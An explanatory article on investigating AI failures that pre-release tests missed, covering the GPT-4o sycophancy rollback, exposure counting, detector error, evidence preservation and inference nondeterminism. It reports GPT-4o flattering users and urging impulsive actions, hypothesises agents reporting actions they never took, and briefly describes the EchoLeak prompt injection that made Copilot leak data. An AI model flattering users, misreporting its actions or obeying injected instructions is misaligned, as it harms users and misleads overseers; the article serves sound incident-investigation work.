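# Investigating AI failures that offline tests missed: from preserved traces to re-release

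## What an offline-to-production failure is

Developers test an AI system before they release it, but some systems that pass still fail once the public is using them. "AI system" here means the model together with its prompts, tools, memory, serving software and safeguards. An offline test is a test developers run before release, on inputs they have chosen or recorded, with no effect on real users. Production is the system in real use, with real people, data and consequences. When offline tests miss a failure, an investigator has to explain both why the system misbehaved and why the tests did not detect the problem. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a useful first example because the company published a fairly detailed account of both.

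### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account of the episode. The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported the exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation for which the paper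 interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback left a milder form of the behaviour in place. Staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one GG, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, shortly after a California judge had consolidated 13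 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harms among ChatGPT users. Those suits do not measure the effects of HH, which was live for only a few days.

OpenAI updates a model by fine-tuning it on examples of good responses and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' clicks sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say more bluntly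 that the company had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This explanation is plausible, but neither account describes an experiment in which engineers removed one change and trained the model again, so it remains a well-informed hypothesis.

### How a release passes from test to production

The update went through a review with several stages, whose names recur in any investigation of this kind. The smallest unit is a single test, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides into a task (defined inputs and a criterion of success), a trial (one attempt at the task, since outputs vary from run to run) and a grader (the code, model or person that scores the attempt). The trace is the time-ordered record of one run, with its inputs, outputs, tool calls, tool results and configuration. A trace can mislead, as in Anthropic's example of a booking agent that ends its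 run by saying it has booked a flight, which has to be confirmed by checking for the reservation in the airline's database.

A test suite is the whole set of offline tests on which a release decision rests, together with their inputs, environment and graders. After it come stages that involve real users. In an A/B test, developers give two versions to two groups of users over the same period and compare the results. In a canary they release the new version to a small share of real traffic and watch it before deciding whether to widen the release. The usual order, with what each stage returned in April 2025, was roughly this:

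| Stage | What happens there | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Graders score responses to prepared inputs on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good; no test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly attempts at direct harm by a malicious user, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health; a bad result can block the launch | HH was among the top-scoring candidates |
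| Hands-on testing by experts | Staff talk with the model and judge how it feels | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | A small number of users try the new version | Users preferred it and came back more often |
| Canary | A small share of traffic, watched before the release widens | OpenAI's account mentions none |
| Full production | Everyone has the new version; staff monitor it | Complaints at once, rollback within days |

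The two accounts differ on the order of the middle rows. OpenAI lists the hands-on testing, which its staff call "vibe checks", before the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put it afterwards. If they are right, the testers were objecting to a version that had already won the A/B test.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on release engineering, describes a canary as effectively a form of A/B test, though the two differ in purpose and pace. A canary is meant to limit damage. In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails on 20% of the requests it receives, but because it gets only 5% of traffic, it causes failures on only 1% of all requests while engineers discover the problem. *Canary Release*, a short guide to the practice, explains that an A/B test can need days to reach statistical significance, while engineers want a canary to finish in minutes or hours.

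That arithmetic helps only if the number on the dashboard moves when the system goes wrong. Google's example uses error codes, and in April 2025 a flattering answer to a bad business plan would have produced no error code. OpenAI's A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which flattery can improve. A canary that watched the same figures would very likely have passed HH too. (Measuring the wrong thing is one of several kinds of false assumption that tests can contain.)

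### The definition

An offline-to-production failure is a production failure of a kind the developer relied on its test suite to catch, but that the suite missed.

The word "relied" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. The definition doesn't require a dedicated test for the problem, and I think requiring one would make it too easy to excuse a test suite. So although OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, it could still have been relying on its suite to find sycophancy.

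OpenAI treated its offline results, which covered personality, as a proxy for how useful the model was to its users. Its Model Spec, the published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on the subject. When the behaviour tests looked good, the company counted that in favour of launching.

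A developer relied on offline tests in this sense only if it committed before release that the system would not do a certain thing, and treated clean test results as evidence of this when deciding to release. Investigators should look for both in documents written before the failure, because afterwards the developer has an incentive to say that nobody expected the tests to cover that behavior.

A test for sycophancy was possible, since Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI had its own by August 2025, and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main, where lower is better. It is less clear whether such a test would have stopped the release of HH, because the card gives no score for HH. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler wrote that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and asked what those tests would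 have shown if it had.

Several other problems that occur after a release resemble this kind of failure but call for a different inquiry. One is an outage, in which the service stops answering or returns errors. The software developer Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was a personality bug. ChatGPT kept answering throughout that incident, so the comparison fits the quality of the write-up but not the type of failure. An outage meets the definition only if the suite included a test, such as a load test, that the developer trusted to rule it out.

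A developer may also know of a weakness and release the model anyway. The *GPT-5 System Card* reported that gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, and that the differences were statistically significant. OpenAI judged the sexually exploitative outputs to be of low severity, promised improvements and released the model. If users later met those faults at about the measured rate, the tests would have been accurate, though one could still criticize OpenAI's decision to accept the risk.

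The same goes for a warning that decision-makers override. At the time of the April update, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. Suppose a deception test had returned a bad score, the company had launched anyway, and users had then encountered the deception it measured. Fixing the tests would not help, because the fault lay in who could stop a release and on what grounds.

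That leaves ordinary bad luck, which needs numbers.

### A correct forecast of 1 failure in 10,000

Suppose a suite correctly forecasts that a system will fail on 1 request in 10,000, and the service handles 10 million requests a day. It will then fail about 1,000 times a day. Some of those failures may be bad enough to attract press coverage, but they are not offline-to-production failures, because the tests forecast them. If the failures are independent of one another, the daily count will stay within about 60 of 1,000 on most days (two standard deviations, each the square root of 1,000), so a day with 1,050 failures needs no special explanation. A steady 5,000 a day would mean that the forecast was wrong, and the definition would apply. If even 1,000 a day was too many, the people who approved the release should have multiplied the forecast failure rate by the expected traffic before approving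 it.

The case changes if the suite never made the forecast and merely came back clean. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day. With a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a suite of 1,000 independent trials will show no failure at all about 90% of the time (0.9999 to the power 1,000). It takes about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. A developer who read the clean result as evidence that the failure does not happen has suffered an offline-to-production failure, even if the test inputs resembled real traffic perfectly. Jones and colleagues separate these two causes. Deployment queries may differ from test queries, or there may simply be far more of them. They write the chance of at least one failure in *n* requests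 as

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that request *i* produces the bad behaviour. If every *p* is 0.0001, the result is about 10% for 1,000 requests and a practical certainty for 10 million.

The probabilities are rarely all equal, though. Jones and colleagues observe that risk often concentrates in the queries most likely to elicit the behaviour. An average of 1 in 10,000 can mean that every request carries the same tiny risk. It can also mean that one request in 10,000, perhaps always from the same sort of person in the same sort of trouble, fails every time. A suite could get the average right and miss this completely, and if the developer had relied on it to show that no group of users fared much worse than the rest, the definition would apply to that group. Small shares can also be large crowds: OpenAI estimated, in figures that Hill and Valentino-DeVries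 cite, that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people. (That figure describes the users' condition. It does not count errors by the model.)

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from a small test suite by estimating the probability of a bad output for each query, instead of recording a pass or fail. They then fit a curve to the ten highest values and extrapolate it to larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is useful, but the margin is wide enough that a forecast should include a range, or nobody will be able to tell afterwards whether it was wrong. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which is often in doubt.

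### Unease that never became a result

The second hard case is the April update itself. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. This could count as a failure that the suite missed or as a warning that the company overrode.

Accounts of the warning differ. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the model's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the channel never fed into the formal review, but the employees described a much more specific warning than OpenAI did.

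Hands-on testing before release can be part of a test suite, with a person as the grader. But the testers' feedback in April did not amount to a test result on either account. Anthropic suggests that a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and a second expert could not check "it feels off". No one had written down the behaviour, collected examples and counted how often it occurred. The rest of the suite gave good results, and OpenAI launched based on those and the A/B test. This case therefore meets the definition of an offline-to-production failure.

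The launch was also a poor decision, as OpenAI itself concluded. Willison thought the biggest miss was that the company let automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks, while Adler stressed the missing tests. An investigation can record both findings but should keep them separate, because they lead to different repairs and neither replaces the other. Sycophancy tests measure how often the model flatters users, while a veto lets testers stop a release over concerns they can't quantify. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. Launching despite the same concerns would count as an override under that rule, because the classification depends on the rules in force at the time of release.

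Once a failure is known to be of this kind, investigators have to establish who and what the faulty version reached, and which records survive to show what it did. They must find the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and the false assumption in the tests. Finally, they have to decide how to repair the test suite and what evidence would justify putting the system back into use, and check whether the repaired tests correctly predict the results of a canary release.

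## How many people and systems were affected

The exposure of a faulty version is the set of requests, people and outside systems it reached, whether or not harm followed. Investigators need an early estimate of exposure because it determines whom to notify and how fast to act. Exposure is easy to confuse with harm, which usually affects only some of the people reached, and with complaints, which depend on who noticed the problem and reported it.

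A 2023 ChatGPT bug shows the difference between exposure and harm. At 1 a.m. on March 20, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests to Redis, the store where it cached user information. Because of a bug in the open-source library that connected to Redis, a cancelled request could leave its data behind, and the next user on that connection might receive it. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, this may have made payment details visible for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour window. The company believed that the number whose details were actually seen by a stranger was "extremely low", since the stranger had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page during those hours. OpenAI told users that their details may have been exposed. If it had waited for proof of harm, it would have left out anyone whose details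 a stranger had read without reporting it.

Complaints are good for finding a fault, but dividing them by the number of users does not give a failure rate. They can lag far behind exposure. Users began reporting worse answers from Anthropic's model Claude in early August 2025, and for weeks the company could not tell those reports from the normal variation in feedback. Publicity can also inflate complaints. Drug-safety researchers call a related problem detection bias, and Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, explain that closer surveillance of one group of patients can make a drug look more harmful than it is. A news story about a degraded chatbot would presumably lead users to watch it more closely, making it look worse than it is.

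### The boundaries of exposure

The period of exposure runs from the first request that a faulty version served to the last. Either end may differ from the date in a change log. In 2023, OpenAI could not rule out that a few emails had been misdirected before March 20. Exposure may also continue after a developer finishes a fix, because the fix may take days to reach every server and people who run the software on their own machines may keep using an old copy.

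The population boundary covers users, versions and platforms, and it can be narrower than the complaints suggest. In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates | Models | Who met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who kept the default, as most did |
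| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions left idle for over an hour, on every turn afterwards |
| Prompt instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Sessions under the new prompt |

The changes also reached two related products, but customers who called the models directly through the API had none of these problems. If Anthropic had announced only that Claude was degraded from March 4 to April 20, it would have needlessly alarmed those customers and included five days in April when none of the three changes was live. It would also have left out how badly the second bug affected people who leave a session open during a break.

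The boundary around outside systems includes everything the faulty version changed elsewhere, and those changes outlast the fault. After OpenAI patched the library in 2023, the misdirected emails showing another subscriber's card type and last four digits stayed in strangers' inboxes. A coding agent that keeps losing its reasoning may have made bad edits to a customer's repository, and those stay until someone finds them. Investigators should count these effects on outside systems in their own units (emails, edits, orders, payments), because one bad run can produce dozens or none.

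First notices can rarely cover all this. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three API services within minutes of the investigation opening on October 27, 2026, but gave no count of users. That is reasonable at the start, as long as someone adds the missing information later.

### Stopping exposure from growing

If a service handles 10 million requests a day and 1% of them fail, each hour of deliberation adds about 4,200 failed requests. Developers usually have four ways to stop the failures, and the right one depends on how much they already know.

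A rollback, which restores an earlier version, is the usual choice when a team knows which change caused the problem and trusts the version before it. The GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours and restored a model that was itself somewhat sycophantic. Rolling back a model also does not fix faults in the software around it, and a careless rollback can destroy evidence.

A team can pause the service without diagnosing the failure, but every user loses access. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023, when it was showing some users other users' data. Pausing seems right when the damage can't be undone, but hard to justify when the only problem is slightly worse writing.

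Narrowing access means continuing to serve only the users, models or platforms where the system works properly. It is less disruptive than a pause, but it requires correctly identifying which of them are affected. In the spring of 2026, for instance, Anthropic could in principle have stopped people from resuming sessions idle for over an hour and kept serving everyone else, but only after discovering that idleness was the trigger, which took more than a week.

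Disabling a tool or feature suits a fault that causes harm only through that tool or feature. After ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their chat history, OpenAI brought the service back without the history and restored it later. Disabling an agent's tool can create new risks. An ordering agent that can no longer place orders may still tell customers that it has placed them, and developers may never have tested the agent without that tool.

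### The routing bug of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives figures that show how one fault affected more requests over time. Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming version of its model Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window of 1 million tokens, meaning it could take in that many word fragments at once. From August 5, Anthropic's routing software sent some ordinary, shorter requests to those servers, where they got worse answers. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first.

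On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests across servers, which sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, twenty times the original share. Complaints spiked on the 29th, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change because it looked routine. The reports also seemed to contradict each other, because two other bugs, one in a compiler, were degrading answers over part of the same period while many users noticed nothing wrong.

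The misrouting rate varied widely by platform. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, or fewer than one request in 250,000. A Vertex customer could have tested thousands of requests and found no problem. That result would have been accurate for Vertex but would not have applied to Claude Code, where about 30% of the users who made requests during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some of them had many more messages misrouted because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had taken a request, the follow-ups were likely to go to the same server.

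Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. Its incident notice for users, *Model output quality* (2025), included a September 9 entry that dated the bug from August 5 to September 4 and called it resolved. According to the later postmortem, the fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI by September 16, and Bedrock by September 18. Exposure therefore continued for up to two weeks after the end date in the notice, though the rate may have been very low by then. The notice also described the affected Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage". That description fits 0.8% but is a stretch for 16%, and no reader would have guessed from it that nearly a third of Claude Code's active users had encountered the bug.

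Even in the fuller account, Anthropic does not date the period to which the 30% applies, give absolute numbers, or break down how many bad messages each user received. That breakdown matters a good deal because sticky routing could send the same user to a faulty server repeatedly.

### Why the share of requests and the share of users differ

Suppose that 1% of requests fail, each independently of the others. Jones and colleagues' formula for the chance of at least one failure in *n* requests then simplifies to

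1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 30%

for a user with 36 requests. A fault in one request out of a hundred reaches almost a third of such users.

If the system instead picks one server per session and keeps to it, and the same 36 requests fall into three sessions of 12, the user takes the 1% chance three times instead of 36. The chance of seeing any failure is then 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Among 1,000 such users, the expected number of failed requests is 360 either way. Independent failures would affect about 304 people, most of whom would see a single bad answer and try again. With sticky routing, the failures would affect only about 30 people, who would get 12 bad answers in a row and may reasonably conclude that the product is broken.

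Routing was sticky and the fault rate was changing, so Anthropic's 30% did not come from a 1% fault striking independently, although it looks as if it did. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, a user who opened two sessions would have had a 29% chance of landing on a wrong server. At the original rate of 0.8%, a user would have needed about 45 sessions to reach a 30% chance. Most of the affected users therefore probably met the bug after August 29, though the published figures cannot confirm it.

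An exposure report should give the share of requests affected, the share of users affected, and how severely the worst-hit users were affected. It should also state how the system assigns requests to servers, because readers need this to convert one share into the other.

### Counting with a detector that makes mistakes

The logs for the routing bug could in principle show which server handled a request. Many faults leave no such mark, and no team can read a million traces. Investigators then run a detector, often another language model, that flags the traces it judges to be affected. Its sensitivity is the share of affected traces that it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected traces that it leaves unflagged. The flagged traces are a mixture of correct and false alarms:

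flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation and the variance, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to AI judges.

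If the detector flags 0.5% of 1 million traces, it flags 5,000. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.998, the true rate is 0.003 / 0.798, or about 0.376%, so about 3,760 traces are affected. The detector catches roughly 3,010 of them and misses 750. The other 1,990 flags are false alarms.

The answer depends heavily on the specificity, because nearly all the traces are unaffected and even a tiny error rate among them produces a lot of flags:

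| Specificity | False alarms among the 5,000 flags | Estimated affected traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 995 | 5,010 |
| 0.998 | 1,990 | 3,760 |
| 0.997 | 2,990 | 2,510 |
| 0.996 | 3,995 | 1,260 |
| 0.995 | 5,000 | 0 |

Changing the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point changes the estimate by about 1,250. Changing the sensitivity by ten points either way has less effect, giving an estimate of about 4,300 at 0.7 and about 3,340 at 0.9. If the specificity is below 0.995, the formula gives a negative number of affected traces, so the flagged rate and the assumed specificity cannot both be right.

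A detector's specificity is always an estimate, and Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object to treating it as exact. Suppose the 0.998 came from hand-labelling 1,000 unaffected traces, of which the detector wrongly flagged two. The 95% interval for the specificity then runs from about 0.993 to 0.9998, and the number of affected traces could be between zero and about 6,000. With 10,000 such traces, the range narrows to roughly 2,700 to 4,900, before allowing for uncertainty in the sensitivity.

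Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. A rapid HIV test came back positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant women. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, and the standard error is 3.7 points, larger than the estimate itself. In AI research, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one film catalogue from just three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates there were below zero. The interval can also widen sharply when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero.

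When faults are rare, investigators can estimate the count with less labeling by reading a random sample of the flagged traces. They multiply the share that are real by the total number of flags, then divide by the sensitivity. If they read 300 of the 5,000 flagged traces and confirm 180, then about 60% of the flags, or 3,000, are real, and 3,000 / 0.8 gives 3,750 affected traces. With sampling error, the range is about 3,400 to 4,100. Reading 300 flagged traces therefore narrows the estimate more than labeling 10,000 unaffected ones, although the result still depends on knowing the sensitivity.

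Both methods assume that the detector works as well on the incident's traces as on the ones used to check it. This assumption can easily fail across languages, products or platforms, so a team that wants separate figures for each should check the detector on each. To allow for related traces, the team should also calculate its intervals by resampling whole sessions or users. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to match points made by reviewers of scientific papers, resampled whole papers because comparisons within a paper are related.

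### When the search finds nothing

A team may read a random sample of traces and find no failures, perhaps while checking that a fix has worked or that the fault never reached a certain platform. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent traces are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

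For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to doctors for complications they have not yet seen, provided that *n* is above 30. Three thousand clean traces put the failure rate below 0.1%, but a service with 10 million requests a day could still have up to 10,000 failures daily.

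The rule gives too low a bound when failures cluster. If the 3,000 traces came from 250 sessions with sticky routing, the team has closer to 250 independent observations, and the bound is 1.2%. Failures can also be concentrated in one kind of use, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that language models tend to fail in systematic patterns. If only 60 of the 3,000 traces came from sessions resumed after an hour idle, the bound for resumed sessions is 3/60, or 5%, so the sample provides little evidence about a bug like the one in Claude Code.

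Missing logs also weaken it, because the rule covers only the traffic from which the team drew its sample. Runs that crashed, or that the team can't see because of privacy rules, may be more likely than most to have failed. *Missing data as data* gives the example that no burglary reports from 99% of a city's people is decent evidence that burglary is rare there, but no reports from 10% of them is not. If 2% of requests left no trace, then in the worst case all of them failed, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 2.1%.

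The rule also assumes that whoever examined the traces would have recognised a failure. With a detector of sensitivity *s*, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *s*), so a sensitivity of 0.2 makes it five times as large, and a sensitivity of zero leaves no bound. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case close to zero sensitivity. It studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, with an automatic quality gate to report bad conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported none. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 3%, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

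The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An AI judge also read the conversations and recorded a suspected bug in 125 of the 220 in one corpus, but the developers had never connected its notes to the gate. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true rate from the gate's results, because it returns zero or less for any detector that flags nothing. The miss rate may not carry over to other systems, because Zhang and colleagues tested a single agent on generated conversations weighted towards difficult cases, and a single analyst established the 23 defects.

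Before a team relies on a count of zero, it should run the detector on traces it already knows are bad, such as those behind the confirmed complaints. If the detector flags none of 20 known failures, finding nothing in the other million traces is no evidence that they are free of the failure, and people will have to read a random sample of them.

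## Which records to preserve, and what can destroy them

Investigators can explain a failure only from the records that survive it. Some are in the trace of the failed run. Others are in external state, meaning the files, databases and third-party services that affected the run or that the run changed. Many of these records disappear within hours, and a hasty repair can destroy more.

### What a trace must hold

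A trace should let someone who was not there reconstruct the run. Transcripts usually hold less than that. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, defines a transcript as the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the outputs that the tools return. Those are enough for studying how an agent behaved, but they don't identify the software version or the server. A fuller trace would contain the following:

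| Record | What it should include | What investigators can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model, serving software and compiler | Which change came before the failure |
| Full prompt | The exact text that reached the model, with the system prompt | Whether software dropped or altered something on the way |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, probability cut-offs, random seed | Whether an odd word was an unlucky draw |
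| Memory | Stored facts about the user or task, as they stood at the time | Why two people got different answers to one question |
| Retrieved documents | The text itself as well as the link | Whether the model misread a page or the page was wrong |
| Tool calls and results | Arguments, raw results, errors, permissions | Whether an action happened or the model only reported it |
| Routing and hardware | Platform, server, type of chip, size of the batch | Whether failures cluster on certain machines |
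| Safeguard decisions | Each filter's verdict, score and version | Whether a safeguard missed the failure or never ran |
| Times and identifiers | Synchronised clocks, and one identifier that follows the run through every service | Which event came first |

Developers are most likely to record the prompt incorrectly, because they tend to log the conversation as the user saw it. When the Claude Code bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning, a log of the visible conversation would have looked complete. Only a log of the text that reached the model would have shown the gap. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on the Sunday night of the GPT-4o episode, the model stayed the same, so traces that recorded only the model's name would not have separated responses from before and after the change.

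Clock errors can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose an agent sends an email it should not have sent, and a safeguard issues a block two seconds later. If the safeguard's clock runs three seconds slow, the block will appear to come one second before the email. Investigators will then try to find out how the agent got around the block instead of why the block was late.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches records like these to the causes they can reveal. Its framework, which borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, divides causes into three kinds. System factors are fixed features such as the training data, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions.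 Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did, though the term does not imply that agents think as people do. System and contextual factors lead to the cognitive error, which is closest to the harm.

Ezell and colleagues try the framework on EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell's team could tell from the public advisories that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two explanations need different fixes, and choosing between them would take access to the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

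Ezell and colleagues propose that every incident report include the exact version, the non-sensitive settings and a description of the tools. Developers would keep the complete logs and change logs, and give them to investigators on request. This division is sensible but still a proposal, since the EchoLeak analysis was based only on public information.

### External state, in the order it disappears

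An agent that reorders stock for a shop might look up an item in the stock database, see "0 in stock", and order 400. The next morning, the database lists 360. Either the database was wrong when the agent looked or someone has counted the shelves since, and the trace doesn't show which. To find out, investigators need a copy of the database from the time of the order, or its history of changes.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping details of a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, from before, during and after the agent uses the tool. They give the example of a browser agent whose log consists of snapshots, which may not show that someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

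A long-standing rule in digital forensics is to collect the most volatile evidence first (Brezinski and Killalea, *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, 2002). For an AI system, the order is roughly as follows, though how long each record lasts varies a good deal with the developer's setup.

1. **Running processes (seconds to minutes).** These hold the working memory of the servers, open connections, and which requests the server was handling together. A restart erases all of it.
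2. **Sandboxes, caches and temporary files (minutes to hours).** A sandbox is the isolated computer on which an agent runs code, and many systems delete it when the run ends.
3. **Live data (hours to days).** Databases, shared documents, search indexes and the system's stored memories all change through ordinary use.
4. **Other firms' records (days to weeks).** Web pages change, and outside services delete logs on their own schedules. Investigators can't stop this themselves, so they should ask early.
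5. **The developer's own logs and old software builds (weeks to months).** Automatic deletion removes these unless someone suspends it.
6. **Source code, change logs, sent emails and payments (months to years).** These can wait until the others are safe.

A rollback can destroy evidence at several of these levels at once. Restarting the servers clears their memory and temporary files. Installing the old build may delete the only copy of the faulty one. The restored version then writes to the same databases and memory stores, so after a day nobody can tell which version wrote a given entry. The evidence therefore has to be copied before or during the rollback.

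Waiting for records to be copied also does harm, because requests keep failing. At the earlier example's rate of 4,200 failed requests an hour, ten minutes of copying allows about 700 more failures, which is too many if the system is sending out people's payment details.

A team can often protect users and preserve evidence by directing users away from the faulty servers while leaving a few of those servers running, so that their memory, files and software can still be copied. If the system is an agent, the team must also cut the servers' network access and revoke their credentials, because an agent can keep acting after its user has left. If none of this is possible and the harm is irreversible, the team should stop the system at once and record when it did so and what evidence was lost.

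### Why a saved prompt and seed may not reproduce an output

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Fixing the random seed makes the choice repeatable, and setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, because the software then always picks the most probable token. Even so, the same prompt, seed and settings often produce different outputs on a production server.

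Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 gives 0.1, while 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 0.1) gives 0. Servers process several users' requests in batches, and the batch size can affect how a chip divides and orders its sums. The same prompt can then get slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may diverge because each token depends on the ones before it.

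Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, so the split began with a single near-tie at the 103rd. The researchers then rewrote the operations so that the order of the sums no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 completions came out identical, though the model ran more slowly.

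This helps an investigator only if the production system was already running such software when it failed. Switching to it afterwards makes the replays agree with one another, but they may still differ from the original output because the production system added the numbers in a different order.

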